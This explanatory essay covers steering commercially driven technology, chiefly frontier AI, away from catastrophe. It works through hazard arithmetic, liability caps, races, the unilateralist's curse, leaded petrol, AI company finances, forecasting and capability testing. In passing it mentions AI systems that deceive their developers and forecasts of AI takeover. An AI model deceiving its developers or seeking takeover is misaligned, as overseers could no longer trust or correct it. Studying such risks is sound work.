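# Steering commercially driven technology development to reduce the risk of catastrophe

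## What it means to steer a technology

Steering a technology means changing the direction, order, pace or conditions of its development without ending it. Governments do this when they fund one line of research over another or require tests before a product is sold. Research funders, insurers, investors and the companies developing the technology can also do this. The usual reason is that a technology offers quick profit and a small chance of very large harm, mostly to people who have no share in the profit. Leaded petrol, nuclear power and refrigerants that destroyed ozone all raised versions of this problem. Today the main case is frontier AI, the most capable models that companies know how to train.

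A frontier AI company's main input is compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of such a company, which divides its compute among customers, research on stronger AI models and research on safety, in an illustrative split of 45, 50 and 5 percent. Customers pay within the year, and a stronger AI model attracts more of them.

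Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's next model would earn $2 billion in profit in its first year and carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected harm (the cost multiplied by its chance) is $10 billion, five times the profit. But if the company is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss from the disaster is at most $50 million. Releasing the model therefore looks like an easy decision for the company, even if everyone there is honest and right about the odds.

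This is commercially driven development, meaning research and product work whose direction and speed depend mainly on expected profit. The part of the $10 trillion that the company would never pay is an external cost, which is harm that a firm causes to others and does not pay for. The disaster would be a catastrophic surprise, a very large harm that the developers either did not expect or knew was possible but did not count when they decided to build.

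Steering a technology covers the options between leaving the market alone and imposing a ban. If governments leave the market alone, a company will sell its model as soon as doing so is profitable. A ban removes the danger, at least where it is enforced, but also removes all the benefits customers would have gained. With steering, the company might sell to a few customers first, move compute into safety research, buy insurance, or wait until somebody has built a defence. Steering and bans overlap, since a ban on one product can steer an industry towards a substitute.

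Bans also have a mixed record. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviewed many attempted bans and found that they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held, apparently because so few people want it. US export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code crosses borders easily. All of these bans had gaps. A commercial technology normally has several developers and many eager buyers, which makes it especially hard to ban.

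### How a small risk adds up

A chance of disaster means little without a length of time attached. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a month. To find the risk over a year, Gan first adds up the monthly rates to get the cumulative hazard, H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. This gives 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The result is slightly below 12 percent because each month's 1 percent applies only if no catastrophe has happened in the earlier months.

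At the same rate, the probability reaches 45 percent after five years and 70 percent after ten. Hazards also add up across companies. Three firms that each create a hazard of 1 percent a month together create a hazard of 0.36 a year, which gives a 30 percent chance of catastrophe within a year, though each firm sees only its own 1 percent. The 1 percent figure is plausible, since the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested it as a monthly cap for each frontier company.

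The arithmetic is exact, but for AI the inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project's worked example uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months of full-speed development, starting from AI that fully automates software engineering. Gan cites alongside it a group of forecasters who gave a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they conflict less than they seem to.

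### Why slowing down is not automatically safer

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) defines both. State risk builds up with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. For example, every year with nuclear arsenals adds some chance of nuclear war. Step risk comes from an event, such as switching on a new kind of machine for the first time, and does not grow over time.

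A simplified version of Gan's accounting puts the two together:

H = h × T + k

Here h is the monthly hazard of living with the present technology, T is the number of months before the next advance, and k is the hazard of the advance itself. If h is 0.005, T is 12 and k is 0.05, the cumulative hazard is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 10 percent. If development slows so that the same advance takes 24 months, the state risk (hT) doubles to 0.12, the step risk (k) stays at 0.05, and the probability rises to about 16 percent. A complete pause does no better by itself, because it only postpones the step risk while the state risk keeps accumulating.

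So delay helps only if somebody uses the time to make something safer, and in this example even that might not be enough. If safety research in the extra year removed all the danger of the step, the total would still be 0.12, more than the original 0.11. The research would also have to make the technology already in use safer. If the state hazard were ten times smaller, an extra year would add only 0.006, and delay would lower the total if the research cut the danger of the step by more than about an eighth.

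McAleese tried this comparison for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. McAleese guessed that building it in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Waiting clearly reduces total risk if the only other dangers are natural ones such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which add perhaps 0.0001 percent a year. The comparison is much closer when it includes engineered pathogens and other human-made dangers, because a well-behaved superintelligence might have prevented them. McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain, but they rest on a sound rule that delay lowers total risk only while it removes more risk from the delayed technology than it adds everywhere else.

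Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) extend this reasoning into a case for faster technological development in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They first consider a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing at any level where the hazard rate is above zero, catastrophe becomes certain in the long run because the risk keeps accumulating. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. Speed has an ambiguous effect on step risk; if every advance carries a fixed danger, reaching them all sooner leaves the total unchanged. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

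In the simple model, everything that affects the risk speeds up together, including the safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which only the danger speeds up. The hazard is a danger term multiplied by a safeguard factor, which shrinks on a fixed schedule as 1/(1+t)². If the danger grows as (1+t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of long-run survival is e^(−2), about 14 percent. If the danger grows as (1+t)^1.5 instead, the cumulative hazard has no limit and the chance of survival is zero. This uneven case seems more relevant here, because profit speeds up whatever sells rather than all technologies equally. It makes the order in which technologies arrive at least as important as their overall speed.

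### From separating technologies to reordering them

In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) doubted that anyone could block harmful technologies and keep the useful ones. He warned that technology had begun to affect the earth as a whole, and that there was no longer any spare room to absorb the shocks. He argued that banning the worst inventions would not help. The branches of science are so entangled that blocking one for good would mean blocking them all, and useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to "separate the lions from the lambs". Attempts to separate them through military secrecy had worked for perhaps five years. Because harmful techniques have military uses, any country that broke a ban would gain by it. A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement, and a world able to provide that would already have solved its international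 problems. Von Neumann saw "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" as the remaining option.

That is a strong case against permanent separation but a weaker one against temporary separation. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that von Neumann seems to have allowed that people could keep two technologies apart for several years. If AI may soon transform society, several years could matter a great deal.

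In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom granted that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, but argued that people can affect how fast technologies develop and sometimes which comes first. He proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. How much control this takes depends on the danger. A rule that some people break may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because some cheating does limited damage, but a single breach could end humanity if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

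Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile, just as locks are worth fitting even though they won't stop a determined burglar. A technology's commercial potential can also change. Public opposition plausibly made some kinds of nuclear technology too costly to develop, though they might otherwise have sold well. If so, steering can work by changing how profitable a technology is. Nielsen also doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth having early included superintelligence, because he thought it would help against other threats, and Nielsen suspects that few people would include it now.

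Bostrom's pessimism about bans rests on a broader idea, the technology completion conjecture, which says roughly that whatever people can build, somebody eventually will. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, states it more carefully, in terms of capabilities rather than particular devices. Unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Neglecting one route does not prevent this, because general progress eventually makes that route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture could be false, since some capability might stay too difficult forever, or might be within reach but never attract anyone.

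Even if the conjecture is true, it does not specify when a technology will arrive. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and engineers finished most of it in 1991, more than a century and a half later. Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's own day could probably have made the parts. He also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and the opposite order would have spared the Americas enormous epidemics. The technology that arrives first tends to attract the investment and shape the standards and laws that later technologies face. Obtaining a capability does not determine who will use it, or whether anyone will. Most of the harm, or the safety, depends on the path development takes to the endpoint the conjecture describes.

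In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) reworked the proposal for policymakers. Their model is low-emission energy, which governments have advanced to limit the damage from fossil fuels. They ask decision-makers to look across a portfolio of technologies for chances to change their relative timing, by delaying those that raise a given risk or by advancing protective ones, which defend against a dangerous technology, make it safer or replace it. This requires enough foresight to identify the technologies' effects and enough influence to shift their timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes available, and they offer the approach as one way to generate options, which decision-makers would still need to weigh more broadly.

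### What can change, and who can change it

For the company with the $2 billion model, four things are open to change.

| What changes | What it would mean for the company | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Money and compute go to a safer design, or to a defence that ought to exist first | Public and philanthropic funders, investors, the company |
| Pace | Stronger models arrive later, and safety research continues meanwhile | Legislators, regulators, companies that agree to hold back together |
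| Conditions | The model goes on sale only after outside tests, or to a few customers at first | Regulators, large customers, the company |
| Who pays | The company bears more of the cost of a disaster | Legislators, courts, insurers |

Combining direction and pace can change the order in which technologies arrive, as when a funder speeds up a defence while a regulator slows the technology it defends against. Changing who pays for harm works less directly. The company still chooses what to build, but the cost on its books rises from $50 million towards $10 billion, which may make the safer design look like the profitable one.

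None of these actors has all the tools. The company knows its product best and can act within days, but if it slows down alone, its customers can go to a rival. The 2026 calls to slow AI face the same problem. Funders can speed up a protective technology but can seldom stop a dangerous one that has other backers. A government can bind every company on its territory but has much less influence over companies abroad.

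## Finding out why the market favours the riskier path

Companies choose riskier versions of a technology for different reasons. Anyone who wants to steer the technology has to find out which reason applies, because the remedy depends on it. Making a company pay for accidents has little effect if it believes there will be none. Public money for safety research does little to hold back a company that expects to lose its customers next month.

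### One launch, two calculations

Suppose a company can launch a product now or spend a year on safety work first. Launching now earns the company $2 billion and is worth $20 billion to society, including that profit, but carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $1,000 billion. Launching a year later earns $1.5 billion and is worth $18 billion, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.2 percent. The company owns $50 billion and cannot lose more than that.

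| In billions of dollars | Launch now | Launch a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Company's expected loss | 1% × 50 = 0.5 | 0.2% × 50 = 0.1 |
| **Company's expected gain** | **1.5** | **1.4** |
| Value to society | 20 | 18 |
| Society's expected loss | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 0.2% × 1,000 = 2 |
| **Society's expected gain** | **10** | **16** |

The company launches now because that leaves it $100 million better off than waiting. Society would be $6 billion better off if the company waited. A reward for waiting of slightly more than $100 million, or a fee of that size for launching early, would change the company's decision. A government would rarely know the figures well enough to set the fee so exactly.

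The company would do the safety work first if it had more than $62.5 billion to lose. With L billion dollars at stake, launching now is worth 2 − 0.01L billion dollars to the company and launching later is worth 1.5 − 0.002L billion. The two are equal when L is 62.5.

But if L rises above 750, the company does not launch, because even the smaller risk then costs it more than its $1.5 billion profit. Society would lose a product worth $16 billion after allowing for the danger, because the company would pay for most of the harm while collecting only a twelfth of the benefit. Making a company pay for all the damage it might do is therefore not always the best policy.

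### Harm that the company does not pay for

A company may escape the cost of a disaster it causes because the victims have no way to make it pay, which makes their losses an external cost. Even if a court orders full compensation, the company may have only a fraction of the money, so its losses are limited to what it owns.

One way to recognise an external cost is to ask who would be hurt and what they could do about it. Customers can stop buying and workers can demand higher wages, but strangers, foreigners and people not yet born have much less influence over the company. If the company could pay for the damage but doesn't have to, the remedy is to make it pay, through legal liability or a charge on the harmful activity. A safety standard can serve the same purpose where nobody can put a price on the harm.

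A company's loss is capped when the worst plausible damage exceeds what it could pay. Limits on the insurance available are a useful sign of this. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, warned investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Higher legal damages would not help much in such cases, because the company could not pay them. The remedy has to work before the disaster, for example by requiring insurance or safety tests as a condition of launching.

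A cap also changes which risks a company prefers to take. Suppose two designs each have an expected harm of $1 billion. One has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and the other has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1,000 billion. A company that is liable for all the damage but has only $50 billion to pay with expects to lose $1 billion on the first design and $50 million on the second. So even a strict liability law can push the company towards the design that risks a rarer but much larger disaster.

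### Gains now and harm later

Timing can widen the gap further. In the worked example, the company's expected loss from launching now was $500 million. If the disaster would come 20 years later and the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, that loss counts for only about $74 million today, and the advantage of launching now grows from $100 million to about $440 million. By then, the executives who made the decision will probably have collected their bonuses and left.

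If a product pays for itself years before its harm could show, that delay may be why the market favours the riskier path. Remedies bring some of the cost of the harm forward to when the company makes its decision, by requiring a deposit, an insurance premium or a long test before sale, or by holding back part of the executives' pay. Delay also makes it harder to prove who caused the harm, so the company may never pay for it.

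### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol combined an external cost with a long delay. In the early 1920s, knocking, in which part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment, kept manufacturers from building more powerful and efficient car engines. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

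Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. An international labour convention restricted the use of white lead in paint in 1921, and a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned in 1922 that lead from car exhausts might threaten public health. Midgley replied that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done the experiments. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use nearly everywhere before the public noticed.

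Nobody in the 1920s had measured what small doses of lead do over decades. A government committee examined drivers and garage workers, reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban on leaded petrol, and called for further study. Scientists paid by the industry did most of the research that followed.

There were alternatives to lead. Alcohol also prevented knocking, and Midgley had promoted blends of alcohol and petrol. Benzol, a by-product of coal, worked too, although it was toxic. Better refining could also raise the quality of petrol, and Sun Oil sold a lead-free premium fuel from 1927. None of these was perfect. Alcohol was often more expensive, and a blend could separate if water got into the tank.

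But the lead additive was a much better business. About one part in 1,300 was enough to stop the knocking, whereas alcohol had to make up perhaps a tenth of the fuel or more. Oil companies that blended in alcohol would have lost that share of their sales to distillers. Alcohol was also an old fuel that no company could hope to control, while General Motors (GM) held patents on the use of lead. In 1924 GM formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey, and the two companies could then earn money on nearly every gallon of leaded petrol sold.

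The companies behind Ethyl were among the richest in the United States, so a cap on their losses does not explain why they chose lead. The people breathing the exhaust had no way to charge for it and could not have shown whose petrol had harmed them. A tax on each gram of lead would have addressed this by making the alternatives relatively cheaper. Higher compensation for factory workers would have made the plants safer but would not have changed the exhaust. As the United States reduced lead in petrol, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

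### Safety that rivals get for free

Some safety work is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. Suppose five companies sell similar products, and a $100 million research project would show all of them how to prevent a certain accident. If the project would save each company $30 million in expected losses, none will fund it alone, even though together they would save $150 million. The public's savings could be far larger.

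A safety finding is a public good if it would be as useful to competitors as to the company that paid for it. A feature that stops a chatbot from leaking its customers' files is an ordinary product improvement, because customers will pay extra for it. A method for checking whether any advanced AI system is deceiving its developers is much closer to a public good, especially if its inventor publishes it. Governments, philanthropists or the industry as a whole should share the cost of this kind of work.

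### Fear of being overtaken

Competition can push a company to launch early when it would otherwise wait. Suppose the company in the worked example had $100 billion at stake. Launching now would be worth $1 billion to it and launching later $1.3 billion, so it would wait. But suppose a rival might also launch during the year, cutting the company's profit from a delayed launch from $1.5 billion to $0.5 billion. If the chance of this is above 30 percent, the company does better by launching now.

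Economists have built formal models of such races, but this arithmetic is enough to show the pressure to launch. If one company waits and its rival launches an equally dangerous product anyway, the first company has given up its profit and society has gained little safety.

This is the cause if the company would wait provided its competitors had to wait too. The remedy is then a rule or agreement that covers all of them. Companies have a reason to exaggerate the threat from rivals, since it excuses what they wanted to do anyway. It is therefore worth checking how far behind the rivals really are and how quickly customers switch.

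### When one mistake is enough

Even without profit or rivalry, a dangerous project can go ahead because one of the people able to start it has misjudged the risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. They imagine several actors who all want the best for the world. Each separately estimates whether a project would do more good than harm, and each can start it alone. If the project is harmful, whether it goes ahead depends on the actor who most overestimates its value.

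If there are N actors and each has an independent probability p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 20 actors has a 5 percent chance of error, the probability P that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. With five actors, it is about 23 percent. In one of the paper's examples, 20 countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air, and one goes ahead although the other 19 decide against it.

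The paper also gives a real example with lower stakes. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so in 1859, expecting that a few rabbits would do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse is easy to confuse with fear of being overtaken, since in both cases somebody goes ahead while others would prefer to wait. If nobody else could act, a company driven by rivalry would take its time, but an actor who has underestimated the danger would still go ahead. A promise that others will hold back would therefore not stop that actor.

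The simplest remedy is to share evidence before anyone acts. When this is impractical, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor should imagine being the only one in favour and ask what the others' reluctance implies. In one version of their model, the true value of projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors the best threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it reaches 1, so each actor should pass up many projects that look worthwhile.

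The 64 percent figure assumes that the actors make independent mistakes. Companies that read the same research and hire from the same universities will often make the same ones. If all 20 always made the same mistake, the chance of a wrong launch would be only 5 percent, though their agreement would also be much weaker evidence of safety. Actors can also correct for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common idea that it applies to agents of every kind, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational agents could correct for it even without communicating. But in practice, the actor most confident of being right is the least inclined to make the correction.

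A post titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, and its conclusion has some merit. When a project is beneficial, having many independent actors makes it more likely that one of them will see its value. Requiring everyone's consent would produce the opposite error of blocking good projects. If each of 20 actors had a 5 percent chance of wrongly vetoing a good project, the chance of losing it would again be 64 percent. Collective approval therefore makes most sense for projects whose harm would be very large and hard to reverse, and is unnecessary for ordinary products.

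### The pressure on frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies are growing fast. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its adjusted losses widened over the same period (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

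Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 13 times what it was a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Its net loss for those six months was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes it had issued to investors. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

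Investors have put up enormous sums in the hope that this growth will continue. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects his company to be ready for its own share offering in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

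Much of the money goes on compute. The research group Epoch AI found in *Leading AI companies* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending was growing fourfold a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

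Anthropic has also committed to heavy future spending. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports $441 billion of commitments, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts its compute commitments alone at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure is about 13 times the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Commitments on this scale make waiting more expensive, because the company must pay for chips and data centres whether or not it has a new model on sale.

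Customers also seem to move quickly between companies. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, and thinks its models had temporarily lost ground to competitors' in practical use. OpenAI regained momentum in the same period with new models and lower prices. Mowshowitz says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up the development of better AI. He also concludes from the company's filing that it will not slow down on its own, and that most of its proposals for pacing depend on the whole industry taking part. Fear of being overtaken would explain this position, but the position would also suit a company that didn't want to slow down anyway.

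Outside shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders on most matters, because the founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The law also requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders could therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety, though they would still need customers, suppliers and probably more capital.

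It is much less clear how much these companies spend on safety. Gan's split, with 5 percent of compute for safety research, was only an illustration. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses one frontier company's accounts to estimate that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, but that figure does not separate safety research from work on stronger models. It is still relevant to where more safety compute could come from, because in the paper's model, once research takes more than 64 percent of compute, it is better to take additional safety compute from research on stronger models than from customers.

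Another possible measure is the share of a company's published research that concerns safety, which *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares across companies. A commenter objected that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. If so, safety's share of published papers could be far higher than its share of all research. An accurate figure would have to come from inside the companies, and they would first need to agree on what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer in some ways but also easier to sell.

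### What the market does reward

Companies do have commercial reasons to care about safety. Most of OpenAI's revenue comes from business customers, according to Kitson, and businesses have good reason to avoid software that leaks their data or damages their systems. A company that depends on a few thousand highly skilled people also has to take the risk of losing them seriously. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that employees, many of whom joined because of its safety mission, might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values. Some developers hope these incentives will start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the safest.

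Fear of legal trouble can also restrain companies. Sandberg observes that bans affect research and commercial development more than they affect the underlying technology, partly because businesses often avoid lawsuits and uncertain regulation. He also notes that established industries have used public-interest arguments to keep out competitors. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. A company that calls for stricter rules on a new product may be motivated by safety, its own market share, or both.

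These rewards work best for harm that people can see and trace to a company. Ethyl suspended sales of leaded petrol in 1925, after newspapers widely reported the deaths of its workers. It resumed sales the next year, and the slower poisoning from exhaust did not hurt them for decades. Safety can also cost a company revenue. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If that share held throughout the first half of the year, it amounted to roughly $1 billion. A company can decide to give up such income, but it has a strong reason not to look too hard for violations.

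The market also supplies too little useful innovation, for much the same reason that it supplies too much risk. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits in US business from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators captured only about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations. Competitors copied the ideas and prices fell, so consumers received nearly all the benefit.

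The company in the worked example captured 10 percent of the product's value if it launched now. At Nordhaus's average of 2.2 percent, it would earn only $440 million by launching now, less than its expected loss of $500 million. Launching later would earn it about $400 million against an expected loss of $100 million, so it would choose to wait even without intervention. It would give up the product altogether if it had more than about $200 billion at stake, compared with $750 billion in the original example.

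Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of mostly ordinary innovations, and an individual AI company may capture much more or less. But it is still a good reason to avoid remedies that make all innovation more expensive. In the worked example, a fee of $1.6 billion on any launch, early or late, would make the company abandon the product, while a fee of just over $100 million on the early launch alone would make it wait.

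## Looking for catastrophic risks before a technology spreads

A fee on an early launch and most other remedies work only if somebody has already noticed the danger. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people often notice too late. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma.

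Leaded petrol would have been easier to replace before it spread. General Motors could easily have backed a different additive in 1922, when the danger was still uncertain. By the 1970s the evidence was much stronger, but refineries depended on lead and many engines needed it to protect their valves. The United States took more than 20 years to phase it out.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He recommended technologies that stay correctable, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and people can put them right cheaply. It helps if the technology comes in small units that take little time to build, and if an alternative stays in use. Roughly,

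cost of a mistake = harm per year × (years to notice + years to change) + cost of changing

Suppose a technology causes $2 billion of harm a year, and nobody notices for ten years. If replacing it takes another 15 years and $40 billion, the mistake costs 2 × 25 + 40 = $90 billion. If a more flexible design takes two years and $4 billion to replace, the mistake costs 2 × 12 + 4 = $28 billion. A 10 percent chance of such a mistake justifies paying up to $6.2 billion extra for the flexible design, even though nobody yet knows what the harm will be.

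Correctability helps much less against a sudden disaster, because the damage comes before anyone can respond, so some foresight is still needed. Correctability can still limit how far a danger spreads. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it after a bad test result, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### When foresight tends to work

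Sandberg suggests that people can usually anticipate a technology's dangers well enough to act if the dangers follow from one of its defining features, or if the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly.

Nuclear weapons were dangerous because of their defining feature, the energy released by nuclear reactions. Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases nearly as much energy as exploding 20,000 tonnes of TNT, so physicists could tell years before the first bomb that it would be far more destructive than any earlier weapon. They were worse at predicting the details. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo test expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

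AI-written fraud was predictable because language models improved in steps. In *AI-enabled future crime*, Caldwell and colleagues (2020) asked a group of specialists to rank possible crimes. The six most worrying included fraudulent messages tailored to each victim, faked audio and video, and driverless vehicles used as weapons. ChatGPT appeared two years later, and in 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after criminals faked an employee's colleagues on a video call. Attacks with driverless vehicles, however, have not become common.

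Pyotr Ufimtsev's work met none of the conditions. In the 1960s this Soviet physicist found a way to calculate how radar waves scatter from the edges of an object. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft. The equations became a danger to Soviet air defences only in combination with computers powerful enough to apply them to a whole aircraft and a way to fly an awkwardly shaped plane.

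The conditions sort these cases correctly, but this is a weak test because Sandberg used the same cases to illustrate the argument. Sandberg also warns that general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects, are especially hard to judge. AI, which is one of them, has mostly improved in steps but spreads quickly. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its launch.

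### Tracing precursors

One way to look ahead is to list the capabilities a disaster would require, find technologies that already provide some of them, and track how fast those technologies are improving. Sandberg's example is the falling cost of reading DNA, which suggests that keeping a genome private will eventually be nearly impossible. A few analysts can do this work in months, mostly with public data.

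Simple trends can be surprisingly accurate. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings cut it to about a tenth. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way and colleagues, 2022) compared such trends with the projections of large energy models. On average, the models projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6 percent a year from 2010 to 2020, or about 23 percent in total. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year, or 80 percent in total.

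But a trend in price or performance is not enough to identify the harm. Somebody has to think of the dangerous use first, which the Soviet censors failed to do. Trends can also change speed, and a sudden acceleration leaves the least time to respond.

### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can combine trends with evidence that cannot be plotted on a graph. The choice of forecaster matters, since inventors are often poor judges of their own work. Hiram Maxim, for example, said his machine gun would make war impossible when the writer Havelock Ellis asked him whether it would make war more terrible.

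In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people spent months forecasting catastrophic risks and trying to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1 percent, while the specialists' median was 6 percent, and the gap narrowed little during the tournament.

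Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI did so in July 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated AI in 2026, when he expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below what outside evaluators later estimated at Anthropic.

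Scores on short-term questions may be a poor guide to who is right about extinction, and forecasts of rare disasters are almost impossible to score directly. The usual method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome counts as 0 if nothing happens. Forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent then score 0.0001 and 0.000001, both very close to the perfect score of 0, although the first forecast is ten times the second.

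Companies can also ask their own staff, who have seen more of the evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since.

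METR had reason to distrust such surveys. In its early 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. Even if each person's estimate were right, research as a whole might speed up less, because it could still have to wait for computers to finish experiments.

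### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Tests avoid some of these problems because they examine the technology itself. For an AI model, evaluators set tasks that a harmful act would require, such as breaking into a protected computer network, and see how far the model gets. This is expensive because specialists may need weeks to bring out everything a model can do, and they have to start again with each new version.

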